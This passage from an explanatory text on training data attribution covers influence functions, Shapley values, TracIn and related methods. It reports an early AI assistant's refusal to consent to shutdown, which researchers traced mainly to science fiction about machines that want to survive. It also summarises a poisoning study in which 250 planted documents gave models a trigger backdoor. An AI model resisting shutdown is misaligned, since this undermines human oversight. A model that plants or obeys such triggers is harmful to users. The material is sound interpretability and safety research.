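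Whether the documents overdetermine the behaviour or jointly cause it depends on how we measure the behaviour. Suppose the probability that the model gives the dangerous advice is 20% after training on one document, 90% after two and 95% after three. If we look only at the model's most likely answer, any two documents produce the same result as all three, so the advice is overdetermined. If we track the probability, each document has a leave-one-out effect of five percentage points, so the three are joint causes of the 95%. Bernstein admits that the line between significant and insignificant differences is arbitrary, but without one we return to Lewis's problem that describing effects in too much detail makes almost everything a cause.

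Redundant causes don't always contribute equally. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and the other is only a backup. In one of Bernstein's cases, Suzy throws her rock before Billy can throw his, and he gives up. In another, both throw but Suzy's rock arrives first. Something similar can happen in training. If the model is trained on A1, then A2, then B1, it may already assign high probability to the advice in B1 by the time it reaches B1. The loss is then low, so the gradient is small and B1 hardly changes the parameters. If A2 had been missing, B1 would have produced a larger change and brought about the behaviour.

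Philosophers generally deny that a preempted backup is a cause. B1 has a leave-one-out effect of 0 whether it is a backup or an equal contributor, so we would have to look at the actual updates to tell which it is. Even the updates may not tell us, because gradual training rarely stops a backup completely. B1 still changes the parameters a little, and as the three-step run showed, a small change near the end can survive intact in the final model. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same weakness in research on the internals of neural networks. Tests that switch off one component at a time systematically miss components when each can produce the effect on its own.

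### Degrees of causation

The dispute between individualists and collectivists assumes that a document either is or isn't a cause. Illari and colleagues argue for degrees of causation, partly because people consistently reason that way. In one set of studies, participants read about businesses dumping waste. The more businesses were involved, the less causal participants judged each one to be, although they were just as confident in their judgments. In other studies, participants rated members of a cooking contest team that needed only one high score to win. When three members scored highly, each received a lower rating than a single high scorer did.

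Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a measure that closely predicts such ratings. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. A document in our example becomes decisive once we remove one other document, so its responsibility is 1/2.

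With publishers as the units, A has a responsibility of 1, and B's responsibility depends on whether we allow changes to only some of A's documents. B has 0 if we can only keep or remove A's documents together, but 1/2 if we may remove just one of them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) has a close parallel in which one voter controls a block of eight votes and another a block of three. The larger block is decisive, but the smaller one has a responsibility of 1/2 because it would become decisive if the first voter split the eight votes evenly.

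| | Each document | Publisher A | Publisher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 0, or 1/2 if A's documents can be separated |

As with the three-step run, each measure suits a different purpose. A developer deciding whether to delete one document needs the 0, the 1/3 divides a fixed total, and the 1/2 shows how close a document was to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what they knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten in which one marksman's shot kills and nobody knows whose. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. A publisher who can't know what else is in a training set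 is in a similar position to the marksmen.

### Removing groups of real training data

In real datasets, nobody knows in advance which examples are redundant. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) looked for influential groups in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The researchers trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the images. For each test photograph, they recorded the margin between each classifier's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong class. They then fitted a separate linear formula for each test photograph, which predicts this margin from which training images were present. The formula, called a datamodel, has one weight per training image.

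They then used the weights to estimate the smallest group of training images whose removal would make classifiers misclassify a given photograph. For 300 test photographs, they removed the images with the largest weights in groups of increasing size, retraining each time. About half of the photographs needed at most 200 or 250 removals (the paper gives both figures), and a fifth needed fewer than 40. In over 90% of cases, further retraining confirmed that removing the estimated group was enough. The best of the older methods had to remove more than 600 images per photograph to change a fifth of the predictions. The effect of removing a group was also close to the sum of its weights. For groups of between 10 and 1,280 images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98.

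Sums worked well here because the weights came from models trained with half of the data missing. The three documents show why this matters. Suppose we build random training sets that include each document with probability *p*. Adding A1 changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other two is present, so its average effect is

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is also the weight that a simple linear fit would give it. The weight is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.18 when *p* is 0.9, and about 0.02 when *p* is 0.99. At *p* = 1 it is 0, the leave-one-out effect, and its average over all values of *p* is 1/3, the Shapley value. The two measures therefore differ only in how much of the other data they assume to be present.

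Ilyas and colleagues describe the same pattern for a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the random training sets are large, they nearly always contain enough similar planes, so no single image gets much weight even when the total effect of such images is large. Smaller training sets sometimes contain none of the group, and the fitted formula then shares the group's effect among its members. But smaller sets are worse for finding the few images behind an unusual prediction. No single set of weights can be right for every removal, either. At *p* = 0.5, the weights correctly predict that removing both of A's documents lowers the outcome by 1, but they also predict that removing one lowers it by 0.5, when it has no effect.

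One can also measure the effect of a group directly. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, did this for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. As a reference, they trained one model on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten more, each on all but one class. They computed a standard lower bound on the log-likelihood of a generated image under each model. The influence of a class on the image is the bound under the full model minus the bound under the model trained without that class. To avoid retraining for every group, their method makes the full model unlearn a class. A short extra round of training redirects the model's predictions for that class towards similar images in the other classes, while preserving its predictions for those other classes.

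The unlearning method identified the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, and took about 2 hours instead of 208. Murata and colleagues argue that adding up scores for single examples fails because the effects of groups interact. Their results support this only weakly, because one method based on such scores reached 71.6%, almost the same as theirs, though it took 35 hours. Another did little better than chance (11.8%). In a harder test with artistic styles, the unlearning method agreed with the reference 45.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for a simple measure of visual similarity. In that test, the full model and the reference models all started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pretrained image generator, so the comparison doesn't measure pretraining's contribution.

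Grouping documents does not solve the problem of redundancy, because the groups can be redundant too. If three publishers had written one document each, removing any one publisher's document would have no effect. The investigator would then have to consider groups of publishers. Some behaviours, such as those in the OLMo 3 case below, seem to have no removable group of causes.

### Counting documents or measuring their share

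The size of a group of documents can be measured as a number of documents or as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which of these determines whether planted documents work. The documents taught language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If every model had needed the same share, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues found that the number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning.

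This means that a group's tiny share of the training data is poor evidence that the group didn't cause a behaviour. It also suggests that the clean documents had little to do with the behaviour here. In Shapley terms, they would receive almost no credit, and the planted documents would divide nearly all of it equally. Each would get about 1/250 if there were 250 planted documents and about 1/500 if there were 500, so an attacker who plants more makes each document look less important without weakening the attack. If the attacker is the unit, the attacker's credit is about 1 in both cases. Removing a single planted document probably has no measurable effect in either case, though the experiments don't show exactly how many documents the attack needs, only that the number is between 100 and 250.

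The result may not extend to every harmful behaviour. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger phrase, so clean documents don't teach the model a different response to it. But if some documents give dangerous medical advice, the training data probably also contains correct answers to the same questions. Adding more correct answers could make the dangerous ones less likely, in which case the share of dangerous documents would matter as well as their number. The correct documents would then have negative Shapley values, and a developer who removed some of them could cause the harmful behaviour without adding any bad documents.

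## A language model's answer about being shut down

*Datamodels* and the Shapley value both rely on training many models on different subsets of the data, which is too expensive for a large language model. An influence function needs only one trained model, because it works from the final parameters. Until 2023, researchers had applied the method only to models with up to 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 52 billion.

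The study examined a reply from an early AI assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant replied that it did not, that it enjoyed living and learning, and that it wanted to continue for as long as possible. The reply could come from copying a passage in the training data, from imitating fictional characters, or from planning to survive as a means to some other goal. Identifying the training data that most support the reply might help distinguish these explanations.

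The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but Grosse and colleagues computed influences for four smaller pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The results therefore concern how a model becomes able to give a reply like this before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave this reply instead of another.

### Deriving the score

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss on the *N* passages in the training data, and suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise it. Now give one passage, $z_m$, some extra weight ε. The best parameters become

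$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta)$$

where $L(z_m, \theta)$ is the loss on that passage. Setting ε to 1/*N* adds another copy of the passage, and setting it to −1/*N* removes a copy that is already there.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0 .$$

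We can differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term becomes $H\, d\theta^\star/d\epsilon$, where *H* is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of *J*. The second term leaves only the gradient of the loss on the passage. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star) .$$

This is the change in the parameters per unit of extra weight. To find the change in a behaviour *f*, we multiply by the gradient of *f*:

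$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star) .$$

For the shutdown reply, *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact reply given the prompt. Its gradient, the first factor, gives how much a small change in each parameter would change this log-probability. The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the passage pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into the resulting change in the parameters. They move far in directions where the loss on the whole dataset is nearly flat, but only a little where it rises steeply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other data.

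A small example shows how accurate the formula is when its assumptions hold. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and four training examples with targets 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the loss on each is ½(θ − *y*)². The best θ is the mean, 0.25, and the Hessian is 1. If the behaviour is θ itself, the fourth example has an influence of −1 × 1 × (0.25 − 1) = 0.75. Multiplying by −1/4 predicts that removing the example will lower θ by 0.1875. Removing it actually lowers θ by 0.25, because the other three targets are all 0. The prediction is too small because the formula makes a linear approximation at ε = 0, but the true response is curved. With *N* examples, the prediction is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true effect, so the error from this source is negligible in a large dataset.

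### Making the inverse affordable

The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert. It may also have no inverse, or have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, *G*, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of the parameters near their current values. The curvature of *G* can be zero but is never negative.

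Damping removes the zeros by adding a positive number, λ, to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction, 0.1 in a second and 0 in a third, and a passage pushes with strength 1 in each. Dividing the push by the curvature gives movements of 0.1, 10 and infinity. With a λ of 0.1, the movements become about 0.1, 5 and 10. Damping therefore has almost no effect where the curvature is high, and limits the movement where it is low. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

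They then approximated *G* with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes the inverse affordable in three steps:

1. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so that one large matrix becomes a separate block for each layer.
2. It replaces each block with two much smaller matrices. A layer's gradient is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals passed back to it. If these two kinds of signal are independent, one matrix for each is enough to reconstruct the block.
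3. It uses the two matrices to find the main directions of curvature, then measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction. This corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries. The two matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and the correction adds 4 million numbers. To apply the damped inverse, EK-FAC rotates a gradient into the main directions, divides each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotates it back. EK-FAC does most of its computation once per model, while the older iterative method, LiSSA, can need thousands of steps for every new output under investigation, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

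Searching the training data still takes a lot of compute, because it requires the gradient of every candidate passage. Covering the whole corpus would take as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Grosse and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they selected the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and reply, which biases the search towards similar wording. In the second, they compressed the gradients for many outputs to fit in memory together, then compared each passage with all of them at once. This let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, still only a fraction of the corpus. They also counted only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters.

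A simpler method omits the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. On a sample of 100,000 passages, it ranked part of a craft tutorial highest for the smallest model's shutdown reply. EK-FAC's top passage was a talk about the Spartans who went knowingly to their deaths, and it contained the phrase "as long as possible". For a question about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 for the simpler method.

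### Which passages ranked highest

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages for the shutdown reply shared short strings of words with it but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One described how Anglican churches in colonial America grew used to existing under their own authority. Another argued that an Israeli governing coalition had no right to "continue existing".

The passages ranked most influential for the 52-billion-parameter model's reply shared few words with it but resembled it in theme. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The search restricted to similar wording found a comic dialogue among the body parts of someone with a chronic illness. Most of the influential passages were science fiction about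 AI systems that behave like people, often with some wish to survive.

Grosse and colleagues also translated the prompt and reply into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages on the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size, which suggests that the larger models had learned something less tied to particular words.

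The researchers conclude that the reply probably came from imitation at an abstract level. They found no nearly identical sentences in the data, and their method could detect copying, since the top passages for famous quotations always contained the quotation. The evidence against planning is weaker. They found no passages about complex plans, which one might expect if the reply had come from planning. But they note that a general ability to plan could draw on so many examples that no single one would rank highly.

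The theme of the top passages also depends partly on which passages the researchers chose to show. They left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, though they could not tell whether such scores were errors or real effects. The unfiltered rankings would look less coherent. The researchers used the same filter for both model sizes, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

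### How concentrated the influence was

An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight outputs of the largest model, including the shutdown reply. Scores above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase in probability of about 11%, were rare, and none exceeded 1. Each output must therefore have depended on a large number of passages.

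Influence was still far from equal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve, though still rare. The tail was especially heavy for the shutdown reply, so it is risky to treat the Hal scene as the most influential passage in the corpus. The part the researchers didn't search could easily contain passages with higher scores.

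### The effect of word order

Grosse and colleagues studied what makes a passage influential by writing artificial ones. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed how much different wordings of it would influence a model's tendency to complete the sentence with his name. Paraphrases had a high influence as long as the name came after the description of the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description altogether made no further difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone and not from its connection with the office.

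Translation showed the same pattern. Passages with English text followed by Mandarin strongly influenced English-to-Mandarin translation, and swapping the order usually reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a model uses its lower layers to process the preceding words and its upper layers to predict the next ones. If so, learning about Pfaff in one set of layers would not directly update what the other set has learned about him.

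Two passages with the same information can therefore contribute very differently to an output. If an investigator groups documents by the facts they state, some documents in a group may contribute almost nothing. However, this finding applies to the influence scores, and models might still learn to connect the two orders during training through changes that the scores can't detect.

### Why the score is not a leave-one-out effect

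The derivation assumed that there is one best set of parameters and that training reaches it. Neither is true of large neural networks. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts the sum of two parameters, *a* + *b*, and the target is 1. The pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit perfectly, and the loss doesn't change if we raise *a* and lower *b* by the same amount. The loss therefore has zero curvature in that direction, so the Hessian is singular and has no inverse. The pair that a retrained model would reach depends on the initial parameters and the path of training, neither of which appears in the formula.

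Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid fitting the data too closely. The gradient at that point isn't zero, so the equation that we differentiated doesn't hold. The Hessian may also have negative curvature in some directions, in which case the formula reverses the push. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the classical formula is undefined under these conditions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the formula's practical results as poor.

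*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a different interpretation of the scores. As Grosse and colleagues summarise the work, it separates the error in influence functions into five sources and finds that most of it comes from the lack of a unique optimum and from incomplete training. The damped formula does not estimate the effect of retraining well, but it does describe another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the set of parameters that minimises

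$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the final parameters, whether or not training has converged. The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on training example *i* has moved from what it was at $\theta^s$. In a language model, it compares the old and new probabilities for the next token, and it doesn't matter which token was correct.

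In plain words, someone takes the finished model and adjusts it to make one passage slightly more likely, while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. The response function describes the resulting model. When ε is 0, any movement away from $\theta^s$ only adds a penalty, so the model stays where it is. This gives the derivation the minimum it needs without assuming that training found one. The same steps as before then lead to

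$$-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. As *Steering by Influence* emphasises, this is the exact influence for the new problem, although it is only an approximation for the old one. Damping also gains a meaning, since λ sets the penalty for moving the parameters.

The two quantities differ widely in the three-step run. Training stopped at θ = 0.875, where the gradient is −0.125 and the curvature is 1. The new formula gives the example an influence of 0.125/(1 + λ), or slightly less than 0.125 if λ is small, but the example's leave-one-out effect was 0.875. This gap illustrates Wei and colleagues' distinction between a model's sensitivity to an example and the example's contribution.

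Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the response function rather than retraining, which they thought would take too much computation. EK-FAC matched the response function about as well as LiSSA did, but the researchers left open whether that function captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss changes where many parameters reorganise together, such as the formation of a new circuit (a group of components that jointly perform a task). Other researchers have since derived influence functions from random training runs, or replaced the inverse Hessian with samples of nearby parameters in Bayesian influence functions. Both approaches come up in later cases.

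### Facts and reasoning

The shutdown reply had many weak and loosely related influences, and a comparison of two other kinds of output suggests when to expect this pattern. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability).

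They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents outside the top 500 contained some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing from the sample.

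The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to demonstrate a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas. A document's influence on one slope question was also a good predictor of its influence on another with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues mostly found no such correlation among control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so superficial resemblance probably doesn't explain the correlation among slope questions.

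Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer, and their influence varied less from question to question. The shutdown reply looks more like a calculation than a recalled fact, because its main influences were examples of a general pattern and none contained the reply itself. If so, a single document is a reasonable causal unit when a model repeats a dangerous instruction, but a poor one when it behaves like a character typical of a whole genre.

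Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they sampled only part of the pretraining data, and that a few rare documents outside the sample could have strongly influenced the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also tested their method by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model, but they removed examples from the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. Removing the examples ranked most influential lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random examples or those selected by a simpler gradient comparison. This supports the method but doesn't test the pretraining rankings. Those rankings also don't account for the effect of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models generated the answers.

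### What a more accurate inverse changed

EK-FAC's assumptions introduce errors that more computation can't reduce. An iterative method like LiSSA can in principle become arbitrarily accurate, but it converges slowly where the curvature is low. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in a method called ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC result and refines it iteratively, using EK-FAC's curvature estimate to take larger steps in flat directions and smaller ones in steep directions. A few hundred iterations were usually enough.

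The researchers tested ASTRA against retraining, using the linear datamodeling score. For most of the datasets, they retrained models on 100 random halves of the data. The models tested included a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. In many of the tests, influence functions computed with ASTRA reached a correlation of around 0.5, and averaging the scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest improvement was for an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC relies on extra assumptions. The averaged scores for that classifier reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

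Directions of low curvature were essential. When the researchers kept only the directions of high curvature, the correlation with retraining fell. This partly explains why earlier iterative calculations performed poorly. Stopping after *J* iterations with a step size of α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(α*J*) to the damping. For instance, stopping after 100 iterations with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1, which would halve the movement in a direction with a curvature of 0.1. Stopping early therefore changes the quantity being calculated, perhaps without the researcher realising it.

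Inaccurate inverses thus caused some of the failures that critics had blamed on the theory. The scores can predict the results of retraining moderately well even when the original assumptions are false. But the tests averaged over random training runs and removed half of the data at a time, so they don't establish how well a score predicts the effect of removing one passage from one run. The tests also didn't involve pretraining a language model, so the shutdown rankings have not been tested this way.

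### A passage with no date

In the shutdown case, Grosse and colleagues treated each sequence of 512 tokens as a separate cause and estimated the effect of increasing its weight very slightly. A sequence this short is often only part of a document. The Hal scene comes from a longer story, and a novel of 130,000 tokens would count as about 250 causes. To treat the whole novel as one cause, or all science fiction in which a machine tries to survive, one could add up the scores of the sequences in it. The total might be large even though each score is small, but it would ignore any redundancy among the sequences. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a model without such a group of sequences, so how much the group actually affected the reply is unknown.

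The unit also leaves out when the model trained on the text. As in the three-step run, the formula uses only the end point of training, so the Hal scene would receive the same score whether the model trained on it in the first hour of pretraining or the last.

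## One example at different points in one training run

Trajectory-based attribution accounts for when an example was seen by following its effect through the actual sequence of training steps. Suppose the forum post recommending three times the safe dose of a painkiller appears once, at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run. We can measure how much the dangerous answer changed at step 1,000, or how much of that change remained at step 10,000. The methods below fall roughly into two groups, according to which of these they measure.

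### Adding up the changes

The simplest method is TracIn, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced to explain individual predictions. Its ideal form measures the loss on the dangerous answer before and after every step that uses the post, and adds up the drops. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss over training.

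This ideal has two practical problems. One would have to know the dangerous answer before training began in order to track its loss. Real training also uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the drop at one step among the members of the batch. A linear approximation solves the second problem. With *z* for the post and *q* for the dangerous answer, the score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(q; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta_t)$$

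where the product is positive if training on the post pushes the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the approximate drops at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the real ones.

To solve the first problem, Garima and colleagues compute the products afterwards, from saved checkpoints. They assume that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints, and they replace the gradient at the moment of use with the gradient at the next checkpoint. Two copies of a text then get the same score wherever they appeared, so the causal unit is now the example rather than the occurrence. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in a sense, because the order would be different in another run, but the score no longer contains information about step 1,000. The method can also score a text that the model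 never trained on, by estimating the effect that training on it would have had at each checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. In one experiment, researchers gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and another method placed less than half of them there. But the 30th checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and the 150th was better for trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

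Garima and colleagues prefer their question to the leave-one-out question because near copies can be redundant causes, and TracIn still credits each copy with the change at the steps that train on it. But as in the three-step run, this credit ignores what later training does to that change.

### Following one change to the end

Unrolled differentiation estimates what is left at the end. Suppose we skip the post at step *k* and change nothing else. Just after that step, the parameters differ from those of the original run by $\delta = \eta_k \nabla \ell(z; \theta_k)$, the push that the post would have given. At the next step, both runs use the same batch, but they start from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ by about $H\delta$, where *H* is the Hessian for that batch. The difference between the runs therefore becomes

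$$\delta - \eta H \delta = (I - \eta H)\,\delta .$$

The same thing happens at every later step. Multiplying all these factors together, and then multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the dangerous answer, gives the estimated rise in that loss:

$$\eta_k \, \nabla \ell(q; \theta_T)^\top \, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{k+1} H_{k+1}) \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_k)$$

A positive result means that the answer would have been less likely without the post.

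The factors have very different effects in different directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, a difference in a direction with a curvature of 5 halves at every step, so about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, each step removes a thousandth of the remaining difference, so 37% remains after 1,000 steps. Where the curvature is negative, the difference grows. With a curvature of −0.5, it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. A post that caused only a small change at the time can therefore have a lasting effect if the change was in a direction where later training did little to shrink it.

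The formula also shows why timing matters. The push depends on the parameters at step *k*, and it is multiplied by fewer factors when the example comes later. A high learning rate at step *k* makes the push larger, and high rates afterwards usually make it fade faster. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a late example gets a small push that fades very little.

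Later data changes the post's influence through the Hessians. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early document about quantum computing. The document has less influence on the final model if many similar ones follow, because they would have taught the model much the same thing. Under the paper's approximation of the Hessian, this effect depends on how strongly the gradients of the earlier and later texts overlap, not on whether they point in the same or opposite directions. Later posts that repeat the dangerous dose and later pages that correct it could therefore both reduce the first post's influence. Similarly, in the three-step run, the fraction of a push that survived didn't depend on the later targets.

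Researchers define skipping an example in different ways. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019), which introduced the method as SGD-influence (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the simple update rule used so far), defines it as removing the example from every batch that contained it, while keeping the initial parameters and the rest of each batch the same. Wang and colleagues remove it from one step only. The two definitions agree if training passes over the data once, as is common for large language models. Otherwise, the unit is the example in the first definition and a single occurrence of it in the second. Both leave the example's place in the batch empty.

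### Cutting the run into segments

Exact unrolling requires the parameters at every step after the post. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats each as stationary, meaning that the gradients and Hessians vary randomly around fixed averages. It estimates these averages from a handful of checkpoints.

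Consider a segment of *K* steps with an average learning rate of $\bar\eta$ and a curvature of σ in some direction. SOURCE estimates the fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment as

$$e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}$$

and multiplies the average gradient of an example within the segment by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\bar\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

to account for both the pushes the example gives and their partial decay before the segment ends. (Dividing by the size of the dataset then gives the effect of one example.) With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, 90% of an earlier change survives where the curvature is 0.01, and practically none where it is 10. To attribute an answer to data in the first of three segments, one calculates the effect at the end of that segment and multiplies it by the fractions that survive the second and third.

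The second expression is close to $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$, where $\lambda = 1/(\bar\eta K)$, which is the damped inverse from the previous case. An influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with the whole run as one segment. Using more segments recovers some information about when an example appeared, but only which segment it was in. Bae and colleagues average over the example's position within the segment and over the random selection of batches, so they don't need to know that the post appeared at step 1,000.

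SOURCE's result depends on where the run is cut into segments. Suppose a run has 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and the curvature in one direction is 0 for the first 100 steps and 0.1 for the rest. A parameter change made in that direction during the first half persists in full until step 100, then shrinks to 37% of its size by the end. If the cut is at step 100, SOURCE gives 37% for the first half and an average of 63% for the second. With no cut, it uses the average curvature of 0.05 and gives 63% for the whole run, which nearly doubles the estimated effect of early examples. Cutting the run into thirds would put the change in curvature inside the middle segment, and that segment's averages would be wrong for the steps on either side of the change.

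Bae and colleagues recommend more segments when the gradients or Hessians change quickly, but SOURCE doesn't locate the changes. In most of their tests, they cut the run into equal thirds. When the developer had trained on two datasets in sequence, they cut at the boundary. A developmental transition (a period in which the model's internal solution changes quickly) need not coincide with either kind of cut.

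SOURCE still predicted the results of retraining better than its competitors on nearly all tasks, including one that used a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters. Its advantage was clearer for models that stopped training after only three passes over the data, where influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE usually did better with several segments than with one. But when the researchers removed just one example, the correlation between predicted and actual retraining results fell sharply for every method.

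### Scoring the run that took place

Wang and colleagues avoid averaging over positions. They record compressed gradients during training, then work backwards from the last step to calculate a Data Value Embedding for each occurrence. The embedding estimates how the occurrence changed the final parameters, and it covers everything in the unrolling formula except the gradient of the answer. Any new answer can then be attributed by multiplying its gradient by each embedding. To calculate an early document's embedding, the method starts with the parameter change made by training on that document, then subtracts the embeddings of later examples, each multiplied by how much that example's gradient overlaps with the early document's.

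Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of a large text collection and calculated the average influence of each batch on the final model's loss. Influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long time, and gradually rose again towards the end. One possible explanation, consistent with the formula, is that early updates are large and the effects of late ones have little time to fade. Choosing better batches only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout, while choosing them in both influential periods gave about the full benefit. This supports the general pattern, but the benefit was measured on ordinary text, and a single document about an unusual subject might not follow the same pattern.

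In-Run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), also scores occurrences in the actual run, but it divides the credit by calculating a Shapley value for each example at each update. It then adds up each example's values over the run. This requires no retraining, and the values for all examples add up to the total fall in the loss during the run.

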